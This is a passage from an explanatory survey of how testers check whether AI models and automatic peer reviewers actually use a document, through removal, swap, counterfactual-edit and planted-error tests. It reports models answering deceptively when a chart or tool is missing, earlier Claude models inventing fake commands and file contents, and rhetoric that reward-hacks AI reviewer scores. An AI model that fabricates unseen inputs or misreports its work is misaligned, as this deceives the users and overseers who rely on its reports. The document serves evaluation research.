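Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in two ways. When it responds as if the image were present, it constructs a plausible picture from the question and uses faint patterns in the wording and options. When it has been told that the image is missing, it reasons cautiously from what the question explicitly states and ignores those patterns. They did not look inside the model, and they call this interpretation inferential. Besides disclosing that the image was missing, the added sentence instructed GPT-5.1 to rely on its own knowledge and to write out a reason, and either instruction could have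 affected the score.

How the tester removes the document affects the result. A model may do worse when told to guess than when an upload silently fails, so asking for a guess can underestimate how much the model can produce without the document. But after a silent failure, the model may notice the gap and ask for the file, and then the tester has no answer to score unless they ask for a guess. As models become more honest about missing inputs, it becomes harder to measure how well they could have done without them.

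### Missing images and attachments in the developers' own tests

AI companies publish safety and performance tests of new models in reports called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a removal test based on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. OpenAI removed all the charts and counted how often a model answered deceptively instead of reporting that the chart was missing. The older model o3 answered deceptively 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on requests with missing content and rewarded it for reporting the problem.

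In a companion test, the question required a web search, but every call to the browsing tool failed. Here o3 was deceptive 61% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 11%.

The improvement on missing charts did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later for GPT-5.2, gives much higher rates:

| Model | Missing chart | Broken browsing tool |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87% | 61% |
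| GPT-5 Thinking | 9% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% (strict format), 34.1% (lenient) | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% (strict format), 54% (lenient) | 9.1% |

OpenAI investigated the increase and found that some prompts had strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer". A model that follows such a rule cannot say that the chart is missing, and GPT-5.2 prioritized the rule. With more lenient rules, its rate dropped from 88.8% to 54%, still well above GPT-5.1's 34.1%, so the strict rules explain only part of the increase. The two cards may also not be fully comparable, since the first does not separate strict prompts from lenient ones.

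The rate for the broken browser hardly changed from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, while the rate for missing charts rose almost tenfold under strict rules. OpenAI also estimated that deception of all kinds in real conversations fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.1 to 1.6% with GPT-5.2. So a model's honesty about one missing input is a poor guide to its honesty about another. The effect of format matters particularly for automatic reviewers, because review forms have many rigid rules. A form that requires a score from 1 to 10 and three weaknesses has no obvious place to report that the paper is missing.

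OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports a related result: on a benchmark of health conversations, GPT-5.4 asked for further context much less often than GPT-5.2. Asking less often made its answers more precise when the user had already supplied enough information, but OpenAI lists weak context-seeking "when information may be missing" among the model's main faults.

Anthropic's test of its model Claude Mythos Preview is closer to the case of a missing document. It used 500 prompts that lacked some context. In some, the user mentioned an attachment that wasn't there. In others, a template had an unfilled blank, or the user referred to an earlier conversation that had never taken place. A model passed if it acknowledged the gap and asked for what was missing. Another 500 prompts asked the model to do things it had no tool for, such as reading a file or querying a database.

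Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview invented missing material less often than earlier Claude models in both sets. The earlier models had often written out a fake command and a fake result, as if they had opened the file or run the query. The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 is unfair because Anthropic had picked prompts on which that model tended to invent things. When Anthropic released the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, it reported a missing-context pass rate of 91.8% for that model and 93.8% for Mythos Preview. At these rates, a model would still invent the missing material in roughly one case out of fifteen, though on prompts chosen to be difficult.

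Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a broader test of about 4,100 simulated sessions, in which another model played the user and tried to provoke bad behavior, and a judge model scored the results. One of the scores covers "input hallucination", which includes inventing or misrepresenting the contents of files. Mythos 5.1 did this significantly less than earlier models. But the score combines cases where the file was missing with cases where the model had the file and described it wrongly, so it can't replace a removal test.

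### Withholding a text

A longer text gives a model more to guess from than a single picture does. A benchmark full of questions about famous facts, like the malaria target year in MGAL, would give a high ratio but be a poor test of whether the model read the document. The simplest remedy is to run every question with and without the document and report both scores.

A tester can also withhold only part of a document, as some studies do when they have models rate scientific papers from just the title and abstract. Langfeldt and colleagues' result amounts to a ratio close to 100%, so the pages after the abstract were not needed to reach that level of agreement with the experts.

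Equal agreement doesn't prove that the model ignored those pages, and it can hide many changed recommendations. Suppose a model recommends accepting or rejecting 100 papers, and its recommendation matches the experts' decision for 70 of them, whether it has the abstract or the whole paper. If the same 70 match both times, the full text changed no recommendations. If only 55 match both times, the full text corrected 15 recommendations and spoiled 15 others, changing 30 without improving the total. If repeated runs on the same input change far fewer than 30, the model was clearly using the full text, though without any benefit. Overall agreement can't distinguish these cases, so a study would also have to report how many individual recommendations changed and how many change between repeated runs anyway.

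Even a rating that never changes is ambiguous, because a model might read every page of a sound paper and find only what the abstract described. To rule this out, the tester needs papers whose full text gives a reason to disagree with the abstract.

Written comments are harder to test than ratings because they have no answer key, but a tester can compare them with comments written without the document. Suppose an automatic reviewer receives only the title of the spam-filter paper and writes 20 reviews of it. It then receives the whole paper and writes a review that makes ten points. Six of these, including the request for more baselines, also appear in the 20 title-only reviews. The reviewer could have made those six points without the paper, so they aren't evidence that it engaged with the paper. The other four, perhaps including an objection to the results for German mail, are more likely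 to show engagement.

If the model writes very long reviews, 20 of them will mention nearly every common fault, so almost any sensible point will have a match. A point without a match may still be an invention, so someone has to check it against the paper. And although the model could have guessed the request for baselines, it may have arrived at it by studying the paper's results table. The comparison therefore identifies points that the paper might have shaped, but can't establish whether it shaped the rest.

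The same comparison can run while a system is in use. Asadi and colleagues describe a companion study on heart images in which a controlling program compared each model's answer with the answer it gave without the image, and also rephrased the questions. The individual models still produced mirages, but the combined system produced none, and its diagnoses remained as accurate as before. A review system would have to generate at least one extra review without the paper each time. The comparison would be most useful for detecting failed uploads, where the two reviews should differ only by chance. If the paper did arrive, a close match would only be a reason to look again, because some papers do have the faults that anyone would guess.

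## Swapping or editing the document and comparing the comments

In a removal test, a model that detects that text is missing may decline to comment. Testers can avoid this by always supplying a complete document and varying its contents. In a swap test, they compare comments across different documents. In a counterfactual edit, they change one detail that ought to matter, such as a number in a results table, and check whether the comment changes too.

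### Matching feedback with the wrong paper

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, ran a large swap test with GPT-4. The model commented on 3,096 papers from *Nature* and related journals and on 1,709 papers from ICLR, the machine-learning conference. GPT-4 then split every review, whether its own or a human's, into separate criticisms and looked for pairs that made the same point. It rated the closeness of each pair from 5 to 10, and the researchers kept only pairs rated 7 or higher. They measured overlap as a simple share:

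overlap = (GPT-4's criticisms that a given human reviewer also made) / (all of GPT-4's criticisms)

The shuffled comparison paired GPT-4's feedback on each paper with human reviews of a different paper from the same journal and broad field or, for ICLR, from the same year.

| Reviews compared | *Nature* journals | ICLR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human, same paper | 30.85% | 39.23% |
| Two humans, same paper | 28.58% | 35.25% |
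| GPT-4 and a human, different papers | 0.43% | 3.91% |

If GPT-4 had written the same feedback for every paper, shuffling would not have changed the overlap. Instead the overlap fell to almost nothing, so GPT-4 was not like the program that always asks for more baselines. About a tenth of the overlap remained at ICLR, probably because the conference's papers are more alike than papers from across a whole branch of science.

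But a model can pass this test using only a paper's topic. "Compare the filter with more spam filters" and "compare the recogniser with more speech recognisers" are the same stock request with the topic filled in, yet a strict matching procedure would treat them as different points. GPT-4 also didn't receive the full text of most *Nature* papers. The researchers gave it only the first 6,500 tokens (short pieces of words) of each paper, and the *Nature* papers averaged about 12,400. A harder test would swap two papers on the same narrow question, such as two papers on spam filters, one with thorough comparisons and one without.

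Another kind of swap test compares a model's reviews of different papers. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, did this for 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. They converted each review into a vector that represents its meaning and measured the cosine similarity between vectors, which has a maximum of 1. Human reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.47, Claude's reviews 0.55 and GPT-5.1's 0.65. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while no phrase in the human reviews reached 1%.

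Part of this gap must be style, since one model wrote all the AI reviews and many people wrote the human ones. The AI reviews of the same paper were also much more alike, at 0.88. Like the shuffled comparison, this result shows that the reviews depended on the paper, but it doesn't show which parts mattered.

### Breaking a paper's logic

To test for closer reading, Dycke and Gurevych kept the paper's topic the same and changed whether its argument held together. They describe the argument as having four levels, in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support the findings that the paper claims to contribute. A finding is sound only if every conclusion under it is sound and the conclusions together are enough to support it. The same rule applies to each conclusion and the results under it.

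The spam-filter paper already has a gap in this structure. Its results, the error rates, support the conclusion that the new filter beats the old one. But the finding that the new filter beats all existing filters needs further conclusions that the paper doesn't have.

Dycke and Gurevych created breaks like this in papers that had been sound. GPT-4o-mini extracted the support structure from each paper, chose the most important finding it could use, and made up to three faulty versions, each with a break at a different level:

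| Level edited | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The claim goes further than the conclusions, for instance by turning a correlation into a cause or dropping a condition | A claim to beat earlier speech models becomes a claim to beat all existing models |
| Conclusion | The text adds a result that the experiments never produced | A 5% gain on a set of maths problems acquires "an even greater improvement of 7%" |
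| Result | A result becomes weaker or reverses, while the claim stays | A consistency score in a table falls from 0.907 to 0.807 |

The model then adjusted the related passages so that the paper still read smoothly, and an LLM judge checked the outcome.

A different model, Phi-4, made four kinds of neutral edit. It switched sentences between active and passive voice, switched spelling between American and British, added small language mistakes, or disturbed the layout by adding spaces and moving tables and captions to the end. A review may change after any edit, so without neutral edits, a tester who sees a lower score after breaking a paper's logic can't tell whether the reviewer noticed the fault.

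The final collection contained 133 accepted papers from six language-processing and machine-learning conferences, with 391 faulty and 540 neutral versions of them. The neutral edits changed slightly more text on average, so the size of the edits could not explain a stronger reaction to the faults.

Dycke and Gurevych tested 12 automatic reviewers. Nine used general models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Phi-4 and two DeepSeek models) with either a generic prompt or one that included the conference's guidelines. TreeReviewer divided the work among several copies of a model. The other two, DeepReviewer and Gao and colleagues' Reviewer2, had been trained on peer reviews.

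### Comparing average effects

The researchers compared the review of each edited version with the review of the original paper on three measures: the number of remarks about the paper's research logic, the share of positive statements, and the overall score. When an edit adds a fault, a good reviewer should make more remarks about the logic, be less positive and give a lower score, while a neutral edit should change little on any of the three.

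The effect of an edit on an outcome is its value in the new review minus its value in the original review. Averaging these differences over all faulty versions gives ATE_fault ("ATE" stands for average treatment effect), and averaging over all neutral versions gives ATE_neutral. The separation index compares the two averages with the spread of the individual neutral effects, σ_neutral:

z = |ATE_fault − ATE_neutral| / σ_neutral

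The table below works through the calculation for the score, with invented numbers for four papers.

| Paper | Original | Faulty version | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The faults changed the scores by −1, −1, 0 and 0, so ATE_fault is −0.5. The neutral edits changed them by −1, +1, 0 and 0, so ATE_neutral is 0 and their standard deviation is about 0.71. The index is 0.5 / 0.71, or about 0.7. Paper A's score dropped from 6 to 5 with the fault, but a change of spelling caused the same drop, so paper A alone doesn't show that the model responded to the fault. Dycke and Gurevych calculate z for each of the three outcomes and take the mean.

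The formula takes an absolute value, so it ignores direction. A reviewer that became more favourable after every fault would get the same index as one that became more critical by the same amount, so the index can be interpreted only alongside the underlying averages.

The researchers also simulated an ideal reviewer to check that the test could detect a good reviewer. It paraphrased GPT-4o-mini's review of the original paper for each edited version. For faulty versions, it also added a comment about the fault and lowered the score.

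None of the 12 real reviewers reacted significantly more to the faults than to the neutral edits on any of the three outcomes, while the ideal reviewer did on all three. The ideal reviewer's separation index was 1.70. The best real reviewer, Reviewer2, scored 0.13, and the others scored between 0.02 and 0.08. Larger models had no clear advantage, since GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Phi-4 both scored just under 0.08 with the generic prompt.

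"Significantly" here means after correcting for the number of tests. With 12 reviewers and three outcomes there were 36 comparisons, and about two should fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance. Two did, both concerning tone, and neither remained significant after the correction.

### How much the negative result proves

Dycke and Gurevych's data don't fully support their conclusions that current automatic reviewers fail to detect faulty logic and that a reviewer unaffected in their test will also fail on real papers. They tested only for a difference, so the reviewers may have reacted to the faults too slightly for the test to detect. To show that an effect is absent, a researcher has to name the smallest effect that would matter and then show that the true effect is smaller. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026), a study of automatic scores for review quality, makes a similar distinction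 between scores with no detectable shift after rewording and scores with positive evidence of stability.

The three outcomes could also miss a real reaction. Suppose a reviewer always raises five concerns about a paper's logic. After the edit, one of the five is that the conclusion contradicts the table, which replaces the usual request for more baselines. That comment depends on the fault, as engagement requires, but the review still contains five remarks about logic and the same share of praise, and the score may not change.

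The ideal reviewer also exaggerates the gap because it paraphrased a single review. Its comments hardly varied between neutral versions, so the spread in the denominator of z was small. A real reviewer that mentioned every fault but also changed some of its other comments each time would score much lower. If a fault adds one remark about logic on average and the number of such remarks normally varies by three, z for that outcome is 0.33. The difference between 1.70 and 0.13 therefore reflects both sensitivity to faults and how little the other comments vary.

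Three postgraduate researchers examined 92 edited versions and judged that 90.2% of the edits harmed the paper's soundness. If the remaining tenth did no harm, the average effect would shrink by about a tenth, far too little to hide a strong reaction. However, the researchers' agreement on this question was only 0.20, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 is perfect, and they found some edits ambiguous, such as the insertion of the word "significant".

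They also had the changes highlighted for them, which made the faults far easier to see than in ordinary reviewing. The experiment didn't measure how human reviewers would have reacted to the same papers. A person might overlook a score of 0.807 in one table, or notice it and decide it doesn't justify a lower rating.

The models may have missed some faults because the relevant text had been cut, not because they reasoned poorly. Dycke and Gurevych shortened papers that exceeded the length each model handles well, and they suspect that Phi-4 lost important content when the guidelines took up part of its limited space. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence of what newer ones can do.

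### Reviews that change after trivial edits

Automatic reviews can also be unstable under neutral edits. For 48 of the papers, Dycke and Gurevych counted the statements shared by the reviews of the original and neutral versions, and divided by the number of distinct statements in the two reviews together. This ratio, the Jaccard index, is 1 if both reviews contain the same statements. It ranged from 0.27 for DeepReviewer to 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini with the generic prompt.

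For two reviews with ten statements each, an index of 0.57 means that about seven of the ten appear in both, and 0.27 means that about four do. These figures are approximate because a model matched the statements, and it was right in only 78% of the cases that people checked. Even so, an author who changed only the spelling could receive a noticeably different list of criticisms.

It isn't clear how much of this change came from the spelling edits rather than chance, because the study does not report how much repeated reviews of the same unedited paper differ. The researchers set most of the models to choose their most likely words, which reduces random variation but may not remove it. They left more randomness in Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer, whose reviews had the least in common (0.32 and 0.27).

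Even when a model gives only a numerical score, that score can vary widely between runs on the same document. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rate the abstracts of 11,513 papers three times, with a low setting for randomness. On average, the rankings from two runs had a correlation of only 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A changed score for one paper is therefore very weak evidence that the model responded to an edit.

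Averages over many papers are much more reliable. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) measured how changing a paper's rhetoric affected GPT-5 mini's scores on average, first with one review per version and then with three. The average effects differed by less than 0.1 points between the two. Chance variation also affects the faulty and neutral versions alike, so Dycke and Gurevych's main comparison remains fair. The lack of repeat reviews matters mostly for the claim that trivial edits themselves change the reviews.

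### Removing methods and exaggerating claims

*Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether effects were small enough to ignore. The researchers had GPT-4o make three damaged versions of each of 508 papers accepted at ICLR 2024. The first exaggerated the paper's novelty and dropped citations to related work, the second removed or obscured important details of the method, and the third added typing errors and disorganised the text. GPT-4o then reviewed the damaged versions.

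The average overall rating, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell by 0.04 when the edited paper exaggerated its novelty, by 0.07 when it lacked method details and by 0.04 when it was poorly presented. Removing the method details left the average soundness score, on a scale from 1 to 4, the same to two decimal places. Li and colleagues confirmed with a test that this score stayed within half a point of the original paper's score.

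Half a point is a wide margin on a four-point scale. If one paper in three lost a full point for soundness, the average would fall by only 0.33 and still count as unchanged. The width hardly matters here because the measured effects were so close to zero, but "equivalent" by this standard doesn't mean a reviewer treated every paper the same.

Removing method details caused a statistically significant decline only in the presentation score. Li and colleagues regard this as their most important finding about the reviewer, because GPT-4o seemed to treat a missing method as a writing problem. But that decline also rounds to 0.00, which is far too small to matter in practice, so the more striking result is that GPT-4o barely penalized missing methods at all.

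GPT-4o both produced the damaged papers and rated them, which complicates the interpretation. When it acted as a meta-reviewer, combining the damaged paper with human reviews and the authors' reply, its ratings rose after all three kinds of damage, by 0.06 to 0.48 points depending on the instructions. Li and colleagues suggest that the model may prefer text it wrote itself, which could cancel out a penalty for the missing content. Neutral rewrites by the same model would have measured that preference separately. Dycke and Gurevych included neutral edits, but they used one model for those edits and another for the faults, so their comparison doesn't fully rule out the same problem.

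### Rewording papers for newer models

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, repeated the neutral half of the experiment with newer models. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each of 504 ICLR 2026 submissions in several styles while keeping the scientific content. One pair of versions imitated native and non-native academic English, both free of mistakes. In the other pair, one version sounded more confident than the other. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and three models with downloadable weights then reviewed the versions.

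Unlike Dycke and Gurevych, they also measured chance variation, by having each model review each of ten papers ten times. On a scale from 1 to 10, scores for the same paper typically varied by about half a point for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 1.24 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Every model gave the native and non-native versions nearly the same average scores, but confidence made a larger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the confident version of 40% of the papers and the cautious version of only 6%. Its average scores were 4.6 for the confident versions and 4.2 for the cautious ones. GPT-5.5 preferred the confident version of 20% and the cautious version of 8%.

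With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the cautious one. Not all of these differences came from the confident tone, because the model also reached different decisions on the native and non-native versions of 16% of the papers. Those reversals were split almost evenly between the two versions, as one would expect from chance, whereas the confident tone made most reversals favor the confident version.

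Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested whether their method could detect a known bias by telling the three commercial models to place substantial weight on linguistic style. All three then clearly preferred the native versions. This check is more realistic than using a simulated ideal reviewer because the biased models kept their usual random variation. It makes the small difference between native and non-native versions in the main experiment more convincing.

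Making a paper sound more or less confident may also change what it claims. "The method appears to improve accuracy" arguably claims less than "the method improves accuracy", even if the results table is the same. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six models scored the cautious versions lower than the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly higher, so most of the effect looks like a penalty for unusually heavy hedging. A reviewer could reasonably ask why authors with good results sound so unsure, but it should not mistake their tone for weaker evidence.

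A less controlled rewrite can raise scores too. Baumann and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 a paper and an AI review of it, and asked it to revise the paper without new experiments. Scores from three AI reviewers rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10. Most changes concerned style, but some added interpretations that the experiments didn't support. Because the rewriting model had seen the review, it could also address the criticisms in the text. A higher score might therefore mean that the reviewer detected a response to its own objection, which would be a form of engagement even if the response had no substance.

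Neither study introduced faults into a paper's logic, so they don't show whether newer systems react more strongly to faults than to changes of wording. Fang and colleagues ran newer systems on 115 of Dycke and Gurevych's faulty papers, and the best system mentioned the fault in 27% of cases. However, they counted mentions and did not compare these reviews with reviews of neutral versions.

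## Planting errors and counting how many are reported

A tester who has planted an error in a paper can also check whether each review reports it. A system's detection rate is the share of planted errors that its reviews report. Suppose the tester changes an error rate in the spam-filter paper's abstract from 12% to 9% but leaves the results table unchanged. If a review points out that the abstract and the table disagree, that comment almost certainly depends on the edited text. The tester can see this from a single review, without averaging over hundreds as Dycke and Gurevych did.

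A review that doesn't mention the error is harder to interpret, because it doesn't show at which step the model failed.

### What a fair count needs

A reviewer must be able to find the planted error from the document alone. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) objects that studies of planted errors rarely establish that the reviewer can. Each of Alharbi's 145 errors left the contradicting evidence in place. For example, one edit changed a speed-up of 2.25× in the introductory text to 2.5×, while the results still gave 2.25×. If the edit had changed both numbers, the paper would have been consistent and no reader could have found the error.

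An edit meant to plant an error does not always create one. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged 33 genuine, 2 not errors and 5 ambiguous. Even a perfect reviewer might score only 83% to 95% on a test like this.

An LLM judge usually decides whether a comment names the planted error. The judge that Fang and colleagues used sometimes accepted a generic request to discuss generalizability as identifying an unsupported claim about several domains. In a check of 50 decisions, 88% of the detections it reported were correct. As an added safeguard, Nguyen and colleagues counted a comment only if it quoted the altered passage at least approximately.

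Finally, the tester needs reviews of the unedited paper, because a reviewer who tells all authors that their conclusions go too far will "detect" every planted overclaim. For *Beyond Imitation*, a study from Sakana AI, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) took their own system's reviews of 26 unedited papers and asked several judges whether the reviews identified any of 130 contradictions that appeared only in the edited versions. With OpenAI's o3 as the judge, 0.1% of the answers were false hits. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6.9% were, which is higher than the detection rate of three of the systems in the study. Teo and colleagues chose o3, although it missed about 13% of the detections in 50 reviews that did identify the contradiction.

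### Detection rates on papers with broken logic

Fang and colleagues counted detections on 115 of Dycke and Gurevych's papers, using three faulty versions of each:

| System | Overstated or reversed finding | Altered result | Unsupported conclusion | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer | 24% | 29% | 27% | 27% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 9% | 26% | 27% | 21% |
| TreeReview | 10% | 20% | 26% | 19% |
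| ReviewRL | 12% | 16% | 22% | 17% |
| AgentReview | 10% | 16% | 20% | 15% |
| DeepReview | 3% | 2% | 9% | 5% |
| CycleReviewer | 1% | 1% | 4% | 2% |

ProReviewer, the researchers' own system, reads a paper section by section and logs claims, open questions and notes. It ran on a model with 8 billion parameters, while AI-Scientist-v2, the strongest of the other systems, ran on one with 397 billion. DeepReview and CycleReviewer, models fine-tuned (trained further) on peer reviews, had learned to write reviews but almost never reported the planted error.

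Dycke and Gurevych had found no significant effect of such errors on the average review. That result is compatible with a detection rate of 20% or more, because detections at about that rate can easily change the average too little to be significant. Suppose each detection adds one remark about the paper's logic, so that a 20% detection rate adds 0.2 remarks per review. If the number of such remarks normally varies by three, as in the earlier example, the separation index is only 0.07, about what most of the reviewers in that study scored overall. Even with hundreds of edited papers, chance alone would typically move the difference between the two averages by about 0.2 remarks.

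The detection rates may also be somewhat too high, because Fang and colleagues report no comparison with unedited papers. If 88% of ProReviewer's hits are correct, its rate falls from 27% to about 24%. False matches could account for much of CycleReviewer's 2%. The two studies also tested mostly different systems. Their results are compatible if automatic reviewers sometimes point out a fault but seldom change their overall assessment of the paper because of it.

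### Errors that the system noted but did not report

When a review doesn't mention a planted error, researchers can check ProReviewer's log to see what the system did. Fang and colleagues read the logs for a sample of 50 missed errors of each type.

ProReviewer recorded the inconsistency in its log for 44% of the unsupported conclusions it failed to report, but gave priority to other weaknesses in the final review. In one example, it marked a claim as weak in the log because the conclusion overstated the results, but listed only missing baselines and limited ablations (tests that remove parts of a method) in the review. ProReviewer reported 27% of the unsupported conclusions, and 44% of the remaining 73% is another 32%, so it noted roughly 59% in total, more than twice as many as it reported. This estimate is rough because the sample was 50. It would also be too high if ProReviewer marks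 many claims in sound papers as weak, and checking that would require the logs for the unedited versions.

In about half of the cases where the agent missed an altered result, it had not compared the text with the changed number in the table or figure. It recorded the claimed improvement as supported, although the table no longer showed one. Of the 50 missed findings, 12 had cause and effect reversed, and both directions sounded plausible unless the reader worked out what the experiment could show.

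### Contradictions graded by importance

Whether a review should mention an error depends partly on how much the error matters. Teo and colleagues accounted for this in their Contradiction Benchmark, which contains 1,164 edited versions of 257 papers from five AI conferences. At first, they had a model contradict randomly chosen sentences, but these ranged from central claims to minor implementation details.

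In the final procedure, Gemini 2.5 Pro turns each paper into a graph. The nodes are claims, evidence, methods, implementation details and theorems, and the links mostly show which node supports which. A node's distance is the smallest number of links between it and a main claim. To make each edited version, GPT-4.1 rewrites one paragraph to contradict one chosen node. In one case, the node was a theorem that the improved algorithms were as fast as the originals. GPT-4.1 described them as slower, which removed the point of the improvement.

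Teo and colleagues' own system, Multi-Layered Review, goes over the paper three times. It first writes an outline, then detailed critical notes, and finally the review. They compared it with LLM-Review, the single-prompt system that Liang and colleagues had tested with GPT-4, here running on GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4. The columns give the detection rate at each distance:

| System | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | All |
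|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Review, GPT-4.1 | 15% | 8% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 6% |
| LLM-Review, Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23% | 8% | 8% | 7% | 16% |
| Multi-Layered Review, one review | 61% | 32% | 20% | 14% | 13% | 28% |
| Multi-Layered Review, four reviews | 73% | 47% | 32% | 27% | 21% | 41% |

For contradictions of a main claim, changing the model from GPT-4.1 to Claude added about 21 points, and changing the system added another 25. Writing four reviews and counting a hit in any of them added 13 more. Some of the 21 points may be due to Claude receiving the passage with the error, because LLM-Review with GPT-4.1 cut papers off after 6,500 tokens and the Claude version did not.

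The separate readings seem to matter less than the instructions. When Teo and colleagues combined the three readings into a single prompt and ran it on 497 of the edited papers, the overall rate was 25%, compared with 28% for the full system on the whole benchmark.

If the four reviews had been independent attempts, each with a 61% chance of success, about 98% of the main-claim contradictions would have appeared in at least one. The actual figure was 73%, so the system tends to miss the same errors repeatedly.

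Detection falls steadily with distance, which Teo and colleagues take as support for their grading. The decline may also reflect how often a paper repeats itself. Authors state a main claim in the abstract, the introduction and the conclusion, so an edit to one of these passages leaves the others contradicting it, while a training setting may appear only once or twice. The edits could also be easier to spot than natural mistakes, since human raters found that 34% of a sample of 50 did not flow from sentence to sentence.

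### Real errors in withdrawn papers

The same system did much worse on real errors. Zhang and Abernethy's WithdrarXiv-Check is a collection of papers withdrawn from the preprint website arXiv, with the stated reason for each withdrawal. Teo and colleagues used the 211 papers of 30 pages or fewer and turned off web search so that the system could not find the reasons online. Multi-Layered Review identified exactly the stated problem in 16% of the papers and a similar problem in 26%.

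The strict standard misses some good comments. In one case, the withdrawal notice mentioned only a flaw in "Lemma 9", and the review said that the correctness of Lemmas 7 and 9 was not convincingly established, particularly an intricate algorithm in Lemma 9. The judge did not accept this as an exact match. The looser standard, however, may count vague comments. AgentReview's rate rose from 6% to 18% under it, and without reviews of comparable sound papers, it is unclear how many of the extra matches were generic doubts about a proof.

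Half of the papers were in mathematics, and the system's looser rate was 32% for papers of up to ten pages but 14% for those of more than twenty. The authors had also missed the errors themselves when they first posted the papers. A contradiction that GPT-4.1 writes into a paragraph is probably much easier to find than a subtle gap in a proof. The main model in these tests, Claude Sonnet 4, dates from 2025, so newer systems may do better on both.

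### Stronger models and explicit instructions

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested newer models on 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers. They planted 357 errors in mathematics, numbers, citations and general consistency, ranging from subtle to blatant. Each model worked with either a one-sentence request for a referee report or a 978-line prompt that told it what to check:

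| Model | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 61% | 64% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 53% | 44% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 37% | 11% | 51% |

Two small open models built for reviewing papers found less than 3% of the errors in either field. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since, so the best current systems probably find more errors than the table shows.

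The long prompt raised Claude Opus 4.7's detection rate on the same machine-learning papers by 28 points, so the model could evidently find many of the errors it missed with the short prompt. A low detection rate after an ordinary request therefore partly reflects what a model tries to check. When Claude Opus 4.7 ran as an agent that could execute code, it wrote 21 multi-line scripts to check the astrophysics papers with the long prompt and none with the short one. Alharbi saw the same effect with two older open models, whose detection rate rose from 12% to 22% when the prompt told them to cross-check the paper's numbers and figures.

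The totals also include citation errors, such as misquoting another paper, which a reviewer may not be able to detect without looking up or remembering the cited paper. On astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 with the long prompt found only 18% of these errors. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, which has to retrieve the cited papers, found 47%. Excluding citation errors, GPT-5.5's rate with the long prompt rises to about 76% in astrophysics and 89% in machine learning.

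Planted errors also differ in how much of the paper a reviewer must read to find them. Given only the text, Pixtral-Large, one of the models Alharbi tested, reported 67% of the invalid statistical claims. One such claim is a "significant" improvement with a p-value of 0.08, which a reader who knows the usual threshold of 0.05 can spot within one sentence. The model reported only 36% of the numbers that contradicted another part of the paper, and none of the reversed trends. Reporting errors that can only be found by comparing two passages is better evidence that a model used more than isolated sentences.

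### Deleted text and long lists of comments

A planted error can also be an omission. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and began deleting text because the first set of errors was too easy to catch. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the study's preregistration details and a statement that the authors had reported all their measures, and no system flagged either omission.

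Deletions are an awkward test of engagement because a reviewer who asks every author whether they reported all their measures would have caught this one without reading the paper. Reviews of the original paper, which still contained the statement, would show whether a reviewer asks the question anyway, but Litvak's count doesn't include them.

Counting reported errors favors long reviews. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors with 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 with 227 comments, and Reviewer3, a commercial system that gives authors a short list of priorities, caught 30 with 125. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, Reviewer3 found 26.5% of the errors, while the best system, OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5, found 71.6%. Nguyen and colleagues note that such a count may undervalue systems that select a few important comments. Reviewer3 may have noticed more errors than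 it reported, as ProReviewer did, but it has no public log to check.

### False alarms and the missing human comparison

A system that objects to everything would catch every planted error, so the detection rate should be reported with a measure of false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues ran their systems on unedited copies and calculated the share of objections that were clearly false. This share was below 10% for most systems, but not for the two small open models. The count excluded objections that were tentative or open to interpretation, so it probably left out most requests for more baselines.

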